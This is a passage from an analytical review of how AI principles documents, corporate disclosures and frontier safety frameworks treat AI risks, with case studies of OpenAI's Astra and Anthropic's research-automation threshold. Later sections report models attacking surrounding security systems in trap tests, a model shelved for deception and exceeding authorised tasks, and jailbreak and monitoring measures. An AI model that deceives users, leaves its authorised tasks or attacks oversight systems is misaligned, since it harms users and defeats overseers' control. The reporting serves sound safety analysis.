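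AGI is a poor stand-in for catastrophic risk in general. A model could help someone make a biological weapon while falling far short of human ability in most fields, and a document that warned of this would not count under AGI unless it used the term. The "misuse and hostile use" category in the study by Schiff and colleagues is a closer match, though it also covers lesser crimes. *Ten Hard Problems* addresses catastrophic risk more directly and finds that few principles documents express caution about dangerous capabilities or weaponisation.

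Dotan credits Zeng and colleagues with the contrary, often-repeated finding that corporations mention AGI "much more" than other institutions do, but the text of their paper makes no such claim. Zeng and colleagues compare types of publisher in a chart of average topic frequency, and they comment that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security. They discuss AGI only to point out that most of the documents do not cover it.

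Dotan may have taken the claim from the chart. Even if companies have the highest average there, that average comes from ten industry documents, including the OpenAI Charter, which is largely about AGI. The chart appears to average mentions of a topic, so one document that repeated the term could raise the whole sector's average. SAP's principles, also among the ten, seem not to mention the topic at all. The comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's rivals and no evidence that companies in general worried more about AGI than governments did.

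All these low counts are also old. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents in April 2019 and Schiff and colleagues in July 2019, so their samples, like the company lists of 2018, predate capable chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) reviews the safety topics in more recent initiatives by companies that build generative AI. It finds that discrimination and hate speech were a primary concern from the beginning, and that cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats gained more attention over the last two years. This fits the spread of frontier safety frameworks over roughly the same period. The review tracks which concerns companies emphasise, whether or not they act on them, and it covers a much narrower group of companies than the earlier studies, so it cannot show how far the 7% in MapAIE has risen.

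### Bundling by codebook

Researchers can bundle risks that the documents kept separate. Jobin and colleagues formed "non-maleficence" by merging codes for safety, security, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, and a few others. Under this heading they found general calls for safe products, worries about lost skills, and warnings of cyberwarfare. In the documents, "harm" most often meant discrimination, violations of privacy, or bodily injury. So a promise not to discriminate could count under both "non-maleficence" and "justice and fairness", while a warning about biological weapons would be hard to see in a total made up mostly of other concerns.

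Fjeld and colleagues' "safety and security" theme has a similar effect because it combines accidents with deliberate attacks. Its 81% count would be possible even if every author worried about malfunctions and none about mass harm.

A merged category can hide large differences between documents. Suppose a researcher collects ten documents, five from companies and five from governments. Four companies promise to test their products for faults, and three of those also promise to check for discrimination. No company mentions weapons. Three governments warn that AI could help someone make a weapon, and a fourth asks for tests for faults and discrimination. The remaining company and government write only about innovation.

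| Code | Companies (of 5) | Governments (of 5) | All (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged: "avoiding harm" | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Split: product faults | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Split: discrimination | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Split: help with weapons | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A researcher using the merged code would report that companies and governments agree, because 80% of each commit to avoiding harm. If the researcher coded the same documents just as carefully with the split codes, they would find that the two groups hardly overlap and that no company mentions weapons.

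Corrêa and colleagues report that only 4% of the guidelines in Hagendorff's review mention sustainability. Dotan reports 73% for that review's combined theme of the common good, sustainability and well-being. Both figures could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the second would think that most guideline authors cared about the environment.

The choice of search terms can matter as much as the choice of categories. In MapAIE, a filter based on the keywords of Jobin and colleagues assigned 78 of the 436 documents, or 18%, to justice and fairness. A different set of keywords gave 48%, and a search for "fair" or "fairness" matched 72%. The word "privacy" appears in 305 documents, yet the first filter assigned only 106 to the privacy theme.

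Keyword searches also match irrelevant passages. Zeng and colleagues included "test" and "validation" among their terms for safety, so a company that promised to test its software could score on safety without mentioning any danger. They noticed the same problem with the word "race", which refers to competition between countries in one document and to ethnicity in another.

Splitting categories also has drawbacks. Schiff and colleagues warn that a short list may conflate distinct ideas, while a list that separates every idea is too long to be useful. They kept bias and inequality separate because many authors discussed them separately, but their coders sometimes struggled to tell which one a passage referred to. Finer categories also leave fewer documents in each, which makes small differences between groups less reliable.

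Language models can now do the coding, but the instructions they are given may build in the bundling. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research papers on AI ethics and AI safety, had a model write the codebook and group related codes into themes. The prompt required the model to put every code in exactly one theme and suggested between 6 and 15 themes. A code for biological misuse could therefore go under security or under catastrophic risk, but not both. Researchers using a method like this can quickly rerun the analysis with different groupings to see which results hold, a check that would have taken Schiff and colleagues many more weeks of reading.

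### Frequency and priority

The most common principle is not necessarily the one that authors care about most. Jobin and colleagues write that it remains unclear which principles should take priority, yet they come close to inferring priority from their counts. Because 60 documents referred to avoiding harm and only 41 to doing good, they conclude that preventing harm appears to take precedence for the AI community. But their category for avoiding harm combined nine codes and the one for doing good only six, so documents had more ways to match the first. Dignity, which had a single code, appeared in 13 documents.

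A topic can also be common because it is useful for many purposes. Jobin and colleagues note an argument that transparency is less an ethical principle than a condition for other ethical practices. A lender might promise transparency so that applicants can challenge a refusal, and a developer might promise it so that inspectors can check for dangerous capabilities. Both promises add to the total for transparency, even if the lender ranks fair loans higher and the developer ranks public safety higher.

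Zeng and colleagues caution that a document may leave out a topic because its writers chose a different emphasis. The writers may also have covered the topic elsewhere or thought it too obvious to state, so a low count does not establish indifference. Counts also weigh all documents equally, so a page of principles from a small software firm affects the total as much as a statement by the G7 governments.

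The better defence of these studies is that they map a shared vocabulary. A legislator who wants companies to understand a new rule can use the studies to find terms already in wide use. The studies also expose gaps, such as solidarity, which Jobin and colleagues found in only six documents. Schiff and colleagues argue that topics missing from leading organisations' documents may get too little attention in public debate and policy. Gornet and colleagues found that fairness had spread so evenly through technical, legal and business texts that the term no longer distinguished one kind of author from another.

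Documents may use the same word with opposite meanings. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. A coder looking for privacy would mark both documents in an example that Corrêa and colleagues take from Fjeld and colleagues. A 2018 Chinese white paper treated AI as a way to learn more about people than they had agreed to disclose, while an Indian strategy paper called for citizens to know enough to give real consent.

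Counting what organisations plan to do would reveal more about their priorities than counting the topics they name, but the documents contain few plans to count. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether each document proposed monitoring, and whether the monitors would be internal or external. They dropped the idea because the overwhelming majority of documents did not discuss monitoring.

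## Which risks large companies acknowledge, compared with expert judgement

Large companies publicly acknowledge the risk of AI discrimination far more often than most of the risks that specialists consider gravest. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 AI risks. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination. Only four acknowledged that AI systems might acquire dangerous capabilities, and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power among the people who control it.

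This study is much newer than the best-known counts of principles documents. It covers annual reports, sustainability reports and safety frameworks as well as principles, so a company gets credit for mentioning a risk in any of them. But some of its 24 categories combine risks that need very different safeguards, which limits what we can learn from the totals.

### How the study counted acknowledgements

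The researchers sampled the 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They searched each company's website, collected its latest annual report, and had language-model agents look for missed documents. They also invited companies to correct the list, but only 16 replied. The final collection held 539 documents, including 223 annual reports and 64 statements of AI principles or general overviews.

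Software extracted 7,085 passages that contained AI-related terms. A language model then labelled each passage with any of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 74 earlier lists of AI risks. A human reviewer made the final decision for each company and risk.

To count as acknowledging a risk, a document generally had to describe the risk, not just name a related value. In one Intel document, a sentence calling for attention to fairness and privacy received no risk label, while a later warning that models may "perpetuate and amplify" social biases counted as acknowledging discrimination. By this standard, a company could publish a fairness principle and still score zero on discrimination. The coding was not always this strict. L'Oréal's promise not to rely too much on algorithms counted as acknowledging overreliance, although it states a rule of conduct rather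 than a danger.

The researchers checked the model against human coders on 500 passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, but people disagreed fairly often. A few doubtful passages would hardly change the total for discrimination, but only two companies acknowledged misalignment, so a single decision could change that count to one or three.

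### The expert panel

Most of the 24 risks have no accident statistics to rank them by, so the same team used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings.

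For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The next level, "severe", included mass casualties of up to a million deaths and losses of $100 million to $10 billion. The researchers acknowledge that losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit neither level.

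On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These figures are far higher than the 0.01% to 0.35% that forecasting tournaments have produced for the same year, though those estimates were for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths. The panellists were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

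Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, so at most 34 people judged environmental harm and up to 163 judged transparency. If specialists all exaggerate their own subject by a similar amount, the probabilities would be too high but the order could still be right. A separate question is a partial check on this, because every expert chose up to three risks that worried them most from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralization second, with 23.5%. Both are also near the top of the severity ranking.

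The scale equates very different harms. An expert who expected AI-assisted hacking to cost $100 billion could give the same "catastrophic" rating as one who expected a plague to kill a million people. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence about biological weapons alone.

### What companies acknowledged

The top 100 companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, and 32 companies acknowledged none. Companies in the information sector, such as Microsoft and Tencent, averaged 7.1, while those in mining, construction and most kinds of manufacturing averaged 0.6. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

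The table compares some of these results with the panel's estimates. The middle column covers the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models.

| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it | General-purpose developers that acknowledged it (of 13) | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 | 11 | 39.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 | 8 | 50.0% |
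| Fraud and scams | 29 | 6 | 35.8% |
| Loss of privacy | 26 | 9 | 44.0% |
| False information | 16 | 6 | 51.9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 | 4 | 53.9% |
| AI misalignment | 2 | 2 | 39.3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0 | 0 | 53.4% |
| Power centralization | 0 | 0 | 49.6% |

Smaller companies acknowledged risks less often. To estimate the figures for the top 1,000, Saeri and colleagues counted each of the top 100 once and each of the 100 randomly chosen companies nine times, because those 100 represented the other 900. Forty-one companies in the first group and 16 in the second acknowledged discrimination, so the estimate is 41 + (9 × 16) = 185 companies in 1,000, or 18.5%. By the same method, about 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%.

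The weighting also magnifies rare results. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics", a race to build and release AI at the expense of safety, yet the estimate for the top 1,000 is 0.9%, or nine companies. That estimate comes from one company, the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer, which wrote of other companies that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners".

### Severity and acknowledgement

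If companies mostly named the gravest risks, a ranking of risks by severity would look much like a ranking by number of acknowledgements. Spearman's rho measures how closely two such rankings agree. For each risk, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares for all *n* risks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A rho of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. The researchers left out the welfare of AI systems, which the panel could not rate consistently, so *n* is 23. The squared differences in rank sum to 2,352. Competitive dynamics adds a lot to this total because it ranks second for severity but ties for last in acknowledgement. Rho is therefore 1 − 14,112 ÷ 12,144, or about −0.16.

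The 95% confidence interval for rho runs from −0.54, a marked tendency for companies to avoid the gravest risks, to 0.28, a weak tendency to favour them. The data therefore show no clear relation, but with only 23 risks they cannot rule one out in either direction. Saeri and colleagues go further than the interval allows when they call severity and acknowledgement "uncorrelated". The interval does count against a close match between what companies mention and what experts fear, since that would require a rho well above 0.28.

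It is also doubtful that every company should match the experts' ranking. The top 100 include Coca-Cola and the handbag maker Hermès, which have little reason to tell the public that an AI system might copy itself to other computers, one of the dangerous capabilities on the list. The low total of four acknowledgements is therefore less troubling than the failure of nine of the 13 general-purpose developers to mention the risk.

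Companies seemed somewhat more likely to acknowledge risks that threaten their own sector. The expert panel rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and a top-100 company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point. Part of this may reflect how much technology companies publish. The experts rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, so its 18 companies account for about half of the cases where a company faced an "extreme" risk. They would raise the average acknowledgement rate for those cases even if they wrote about every risk regardless of their exposure.

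### What companies mean by "weapons and cyberattacks"

The weapons and cyberattacks category covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company counts as acknowledging all of it if it mentions any part. By that measure, 35 of the top 100 companies acknowledge the category, which experts rate as very severe, so it appears to be a major exception to the pattern.

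The study's supplement gives four examples under this heading, and all four are about hacking. PepsiCo warns that generative AI may help attackers "create new malware", and T-Mobile expects attackers to use AI to avoid detection. Google and Microsoft say AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks. The only example in the supplement that mentions chemical or biological weapons comes from Amazon's safety framework, and the study files it under dangerous capabilities.

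Even the four hacking examples describe two different problems. PepsiCo and T-Mobile are potential victims, and they can respond with better network security. Google and Microsoft describe what a model might enable, and their response would have to include testing and restricting the model itself. The total of 35 does not show how many companies are referring to the second problem.

The examples are only illustrations, so they don't give an exact split. The other results suggest that most of the 35 companies were thinking of attacks on themselves. Twenty-seven of them do not develop general-purpose models. In the group that includes mining, construction and most manufacturing, five of 25 large companies acknowledged the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, while only one acknowledged discrimination. These firms seem more likely to fear being hacked than to worry about helping someone make a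 virus.

If only five of the 35 companies had weapons in mind, and the study had counted only those five with the same severity rating, rho would fall from −0.16 to about −0.28. That is still within the original interval, so the conclusion about severity would not change much. But help with biological weapons would no longer appear to be an exception, and would rank near dangerous capabilities among the risks that large companies seldom mention.

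The two categories also overlap. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both. The company study records no acknowledgement of dangerous capabilities by any electronics manufacturer, a group in which it includes NVIDIA. Yet NVIDIA has published a frontier safety framework that, according to METR's review, covers weapons and cyberattacks. The coders may have counted the framework under weapons instead, or the search may have missed it.

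### Developers on discrimination and misalignment

The gap between how many companies acknowledge discrimination and how many acknowledge misalignment is widest among the general-purpose developers. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. The experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm at almost the same level for both risks, 39.4% for discrimination and 39.3% for misalignment. They also held developers highly responsible for both, with average scores of 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. On these ratings, the developers have good reason to discuss discrimination, but it is unclear why so few discuss misalignment.

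Google and IBM were the two companies that acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI. In its safety framework of May 2024, Google wrote that protection against misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components", leaving the risk mainly for later work. IBM listed several kinds of "misaligned actions" by AI agents, from using deceptive tactics to choosing tools in a biased way. The latter is close to what other companies would call bias.

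One possible explanation is habit. A developer that updates its old principles will keep the passage on bias, but somebody has to decide to add one on misalignment. The study covers only one point in time, so it cannot test this explanation.

The group of 13 is also an odd set of developers, as it includes the chipmakers AMD and Samsung and the software company Salesforce. The study lists model development as the main AI role of only three companies: Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because the researchers chose companies by stock-market value and neither was listed. If they were added and both acknowledged the two risks, the totals would be 13 of 15 (87%) for discrimination and four of 15 (27%) for misalignment. The number of companies that mention misalignment would double, but the gap would shrink only a little.

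The choice of documents may matter more. The researchers wanted statements about the whole company, so they excluded model cards, which are developers' reports on individual models. A developer that tests for deceptive behaviour might describe the results only in a model card. The low figure means that corporate documents rarely mention misalignment, but a developer could be studying the problem and publishing its findings elsewhere.

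Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relation between which companies the experts held responsible for a risk and which companies acknowledge it. This is weak evidence for general-purpose developers, because the experts scored their responsibility between 4.0 and 4.9 for every risk, which leaves little variation to compare. Companies that supply chips, data or computing power are a better test, since their scores range from 2.4 to 4.8. Twelve of these 25 suppliers acknowledged discrimination, although it was among the risks for which the experts held them least responsible. Only ten acknowledged environmental harm, for which the experts held them most responsible. This fits the idea that companies repeat familiar concerns whether or not they are well placed to deal with them.

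### Risks to the company and risks from it

Many of the documents in the study are annual reports, in which companies tell investors what might hurt the business. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 filings of the American version, the 10-K, from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

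They then read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 filings: those of the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks (such as new regulations and lawsuits), eight on competitive risks, five on risks to society (including cyberattacks, bias and privacy), and two on risks to the company's reputation. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities.

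The law encourages this emphasis. A 10-K must describe risks that are material to the business or its investors, and a false or incomplete filing can lead to penalties and lawsuits. A harm to other people belongs in the filing only if it might eventually cost the company money. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting faults in their own systems. They found that the large technology companies tended to blame societal risks on outsiders who misuse AI, and seldom on their own development of it.

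For example, companies describe the race to develop AI as a risk to themselves. They often warn investors that they may fall behind competitors or have to spend enormous sums to keep up. The 10-K study counts this as a competitive risk, one of the most common it found. In the study of 200 companies, "competitive dynamics" means the danger to everyone else when developers rush, and none of the top 100 acknowledged it.

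A similar difference affects some of the figures for risks that companies seem to acknowledge often. A quarter of the top 100 acknowledged the "devaluation of human creativity", but most of the printed examples are about copyright, although the label suggests concern for artists and writers. Disney, for instance, warns that the law may not protect works made with generative AI, which is mainly a risk to its own business. The 10-K study classes concerns about intellectual property as legal risks. Under loss of privacy, the investment firm Blackstone warns that staff or other users might expose confidential information to competitors by typing it into an AI tool, which threatens business secrets as much as anyone's private life.

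Companies' risk disclosures can leave out harm to people outside the company, such as loan applicants. Of the 21 financial and insurance companies in the top 100, 10 acknowledged discrimination and 11 acknowledged fraud. Fraud usually harms the bank directly, while a biased lending model mainly harms the applicant. One member of the expert panel similarly said that a bank is highly vulnerable to bias but the person who doesn't get the loan is extremely vulnerable. A bank has little reason to discuss harm to that person in an annual report for shareholders, unless a regulator might fine the bank.

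These differences also affect how to interpret the count of 32 companies that acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The list has no category for a company's own legal costs or loss of market share, so a company could write a page about the danger of falling behind in AI and still be among the 32.

### Silence, action and mitigation

A company that says nothing about a risk may still be working on it, as American lenders were long before anyone published AI principles. It may keep quiet to protect a competitive advantage or to avoid criticism. A company may also mention a risk without working on it, since adding a sentence about bias to an annual report takes little effort.

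To get closer to what companies actually do, Saeri and colleagues also recorded mitigations, meaning steps that reduce the likelihood or impact of an AI risk. They found at least one in the documents of 71 of the top 100 companies. Only 68 companies acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a mitigation without acknowledging a risk.

The researchers had hoped to match each mitigation to a risk, but the companies rarely gave enough detail. A promise of "human oversight" might mean that a loan officer reviews refusals, or that an engineer can shut down an agent that misbehaves. The coders also struggled to agree on the type of mitigation (kappa between the model and humans was only 0.25 to 0.48), partly because the list of types was an unfinished draft. The figure of 71 therefore shows that most of the largest companies claim to do something about AI risks, but not which risks they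 are reducing.

To make such statements more useful, the researchers propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, plus any specific to their sector and their role in AI. They cite climate reporting in Britain, where compulsory disclosure was associated with lower emissions. They also want companies to state which mitigation addresses which risk. The wording of the list would matter a great deal, because if "weapons and cyberattacks" were a single entry, a developer could describe its network security and leave out whether it had tested its models for help with biological weapons.

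## Separate documents for catastrophic risk

Unlike its principles, a developer's separate document on catastrophic risk usually specifies in advance how capable a model must become before the company has to strengthen its safeguards. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had reached one of these thresholds, so readers can now compare what the companies promised with what they did. The companies themselves wrote the thresholds, judged when they had crossed them, and kept the right to rewrite them.

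A separate document also leaves other risks out on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, covers "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to humanity's existence. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, covers "severe risks" and complements Google's wider safety practices. A biased lending model would almost certainly fall outside both documents, whatever the two companies do about bias elsewhere.

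OpenAI and Anthropic have since each added a document to their voluntary policies that uses the legal definitions of large-scale risk. OpenAI's is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### From a danger to a decision

Each company first chooses which dangers to cover. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself.

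Some companies publish a rule for which risks these documents cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta include a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biased lending would probably fail this test, because lenders discriminated long before they used AI and can undo part of the harm. Help with a biological weapon passes more easily, although it is hard to call the danger "measurable" when researchers can study it only through harmless stand-in tasks.

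Next, the company describes a threat, meaning who might do what with the model. Anthropic describes two scenarios involving biological weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known kind of weapon. In the second, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs develops a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A clear laboratory protocol would help the first group a great deal but the second very little, because the second needs one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design the weapon.

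A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people like the student, and for new weapons if it can substitute for the missing specialist. Neither condition includes a number. The laboratory trial described earlier estimated the most likely benefit to novices at 1.4-fold, and Anthropic's wording doesn't settle whether that would be significant.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, since a model that can break into computers could do harm from inside the company. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another type, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

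Staff then test the model, and if it reaches a threshold, they apply the matching safeguards. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, security against theft of the model, and rewards for outsiders who find "jailbreaks", or ways around the filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated attack system with five months of outside submissions. This goal is much more specific than "safety", though Anthropic did the comparison itself.

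Stelling and colleagues describe how these steps should fit together, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets paired thresholds, so that if a sign of danger reaches one level, the safeguards must reach another, and if they can't, work stops. The tolerance determines how strong the safeguards have to be. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests might be enough under one tolerance but not under a stricter one. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25% for defining a tolerance.

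The last step is the decision to release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, must also approve if the case for release depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks other developers already create.

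### Astra and the cyber threshold

In August and September 2026, OpenAI published an account of nearly all these steps for one model, Astra, and one risk, cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for this risk if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

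On 7 August, after early tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Because of this uncertainty, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. There, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In trials led by experts, it also escaped a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the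 Critical threshold, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level.

The safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with the model's own unauthorised actions. To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still be a weak defence, because an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past the refusals about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and watches suspicious accounts across conversations.

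To test the models' own conduct, OpenAI gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and prepared to release Astra, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It did not state what refusal rate would have been too low. An outsider can therefore see that OpenAI went through the steps of its framework, but could not have worked out the decision from the published rule.

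OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The process also delayed the company's largest planned training run until 28 August.

The framework was not responsible for all of this, however. Its threshold for hacking ability helped to slow Astra down, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an accident with other models, the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

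### A model held back for its conduct

Later in September OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

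This judgement concerned how the model behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. The remedies also differ, since a company can surround a capable model with filters and monitors, but the obvious response to a model that deceives its users is to retrain it. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI had an internal standard strong enough to delay a product than that its published thresholds caused the delay.

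That month OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to set out such judgements in structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a full argument, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI "an aspirational north star", so the proposal is still some way from a working rule.

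Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments that a developer can make in a safety case: the model is unable to do the harm, the controls around it would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Developers could rely on the first argument for most older models. OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra and hacking, so it has to rely on its monitors and on evidence of good conduct, such as the trap tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra apparently failed on conduct.

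Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its earlier policy tied each threshold to a fixed package of protections. In the current one, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk, because it thinks nobody can yet specify the right tests and safeguards far in advance. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

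### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's most recent threshold case concerns the automation of AI research. The fear is that AI could speed up its own development so much that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

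Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of gains in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

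Even with this definition, experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, the outside evaluator, had access to a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The gap of 0.03 between METR's figure and the threshold is far too small to measure reliably, because it depends on an estimate of what progress would have been without AI.

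On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, since the policy lets the company act on an expected doubling. There is a good reason for this, because benchmark results describe models whose research is already finished, and a company that waited for them would always be late. But Anthropic has not named the future models it means or published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

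Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic says it will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and progress reports that an outside expert will review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. For example, developers should be able to show that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

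The list of plans does not include pausing releases, but on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy does promise a delay if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's steps as voluntary actions towards principles he would like to see in law. The pause came 20 days after the threshold announcement, but the timing is weak evidence that the policy caused it.

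### What the frameworks commit companies to

The cases above come from the two companies with the most detailed documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria fell into four equally weighted parts: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what it does about them, and who is in charge. On each criterion, a company got 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment, and 100% for an exemplary one. Vague phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

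| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysis and thresholds | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
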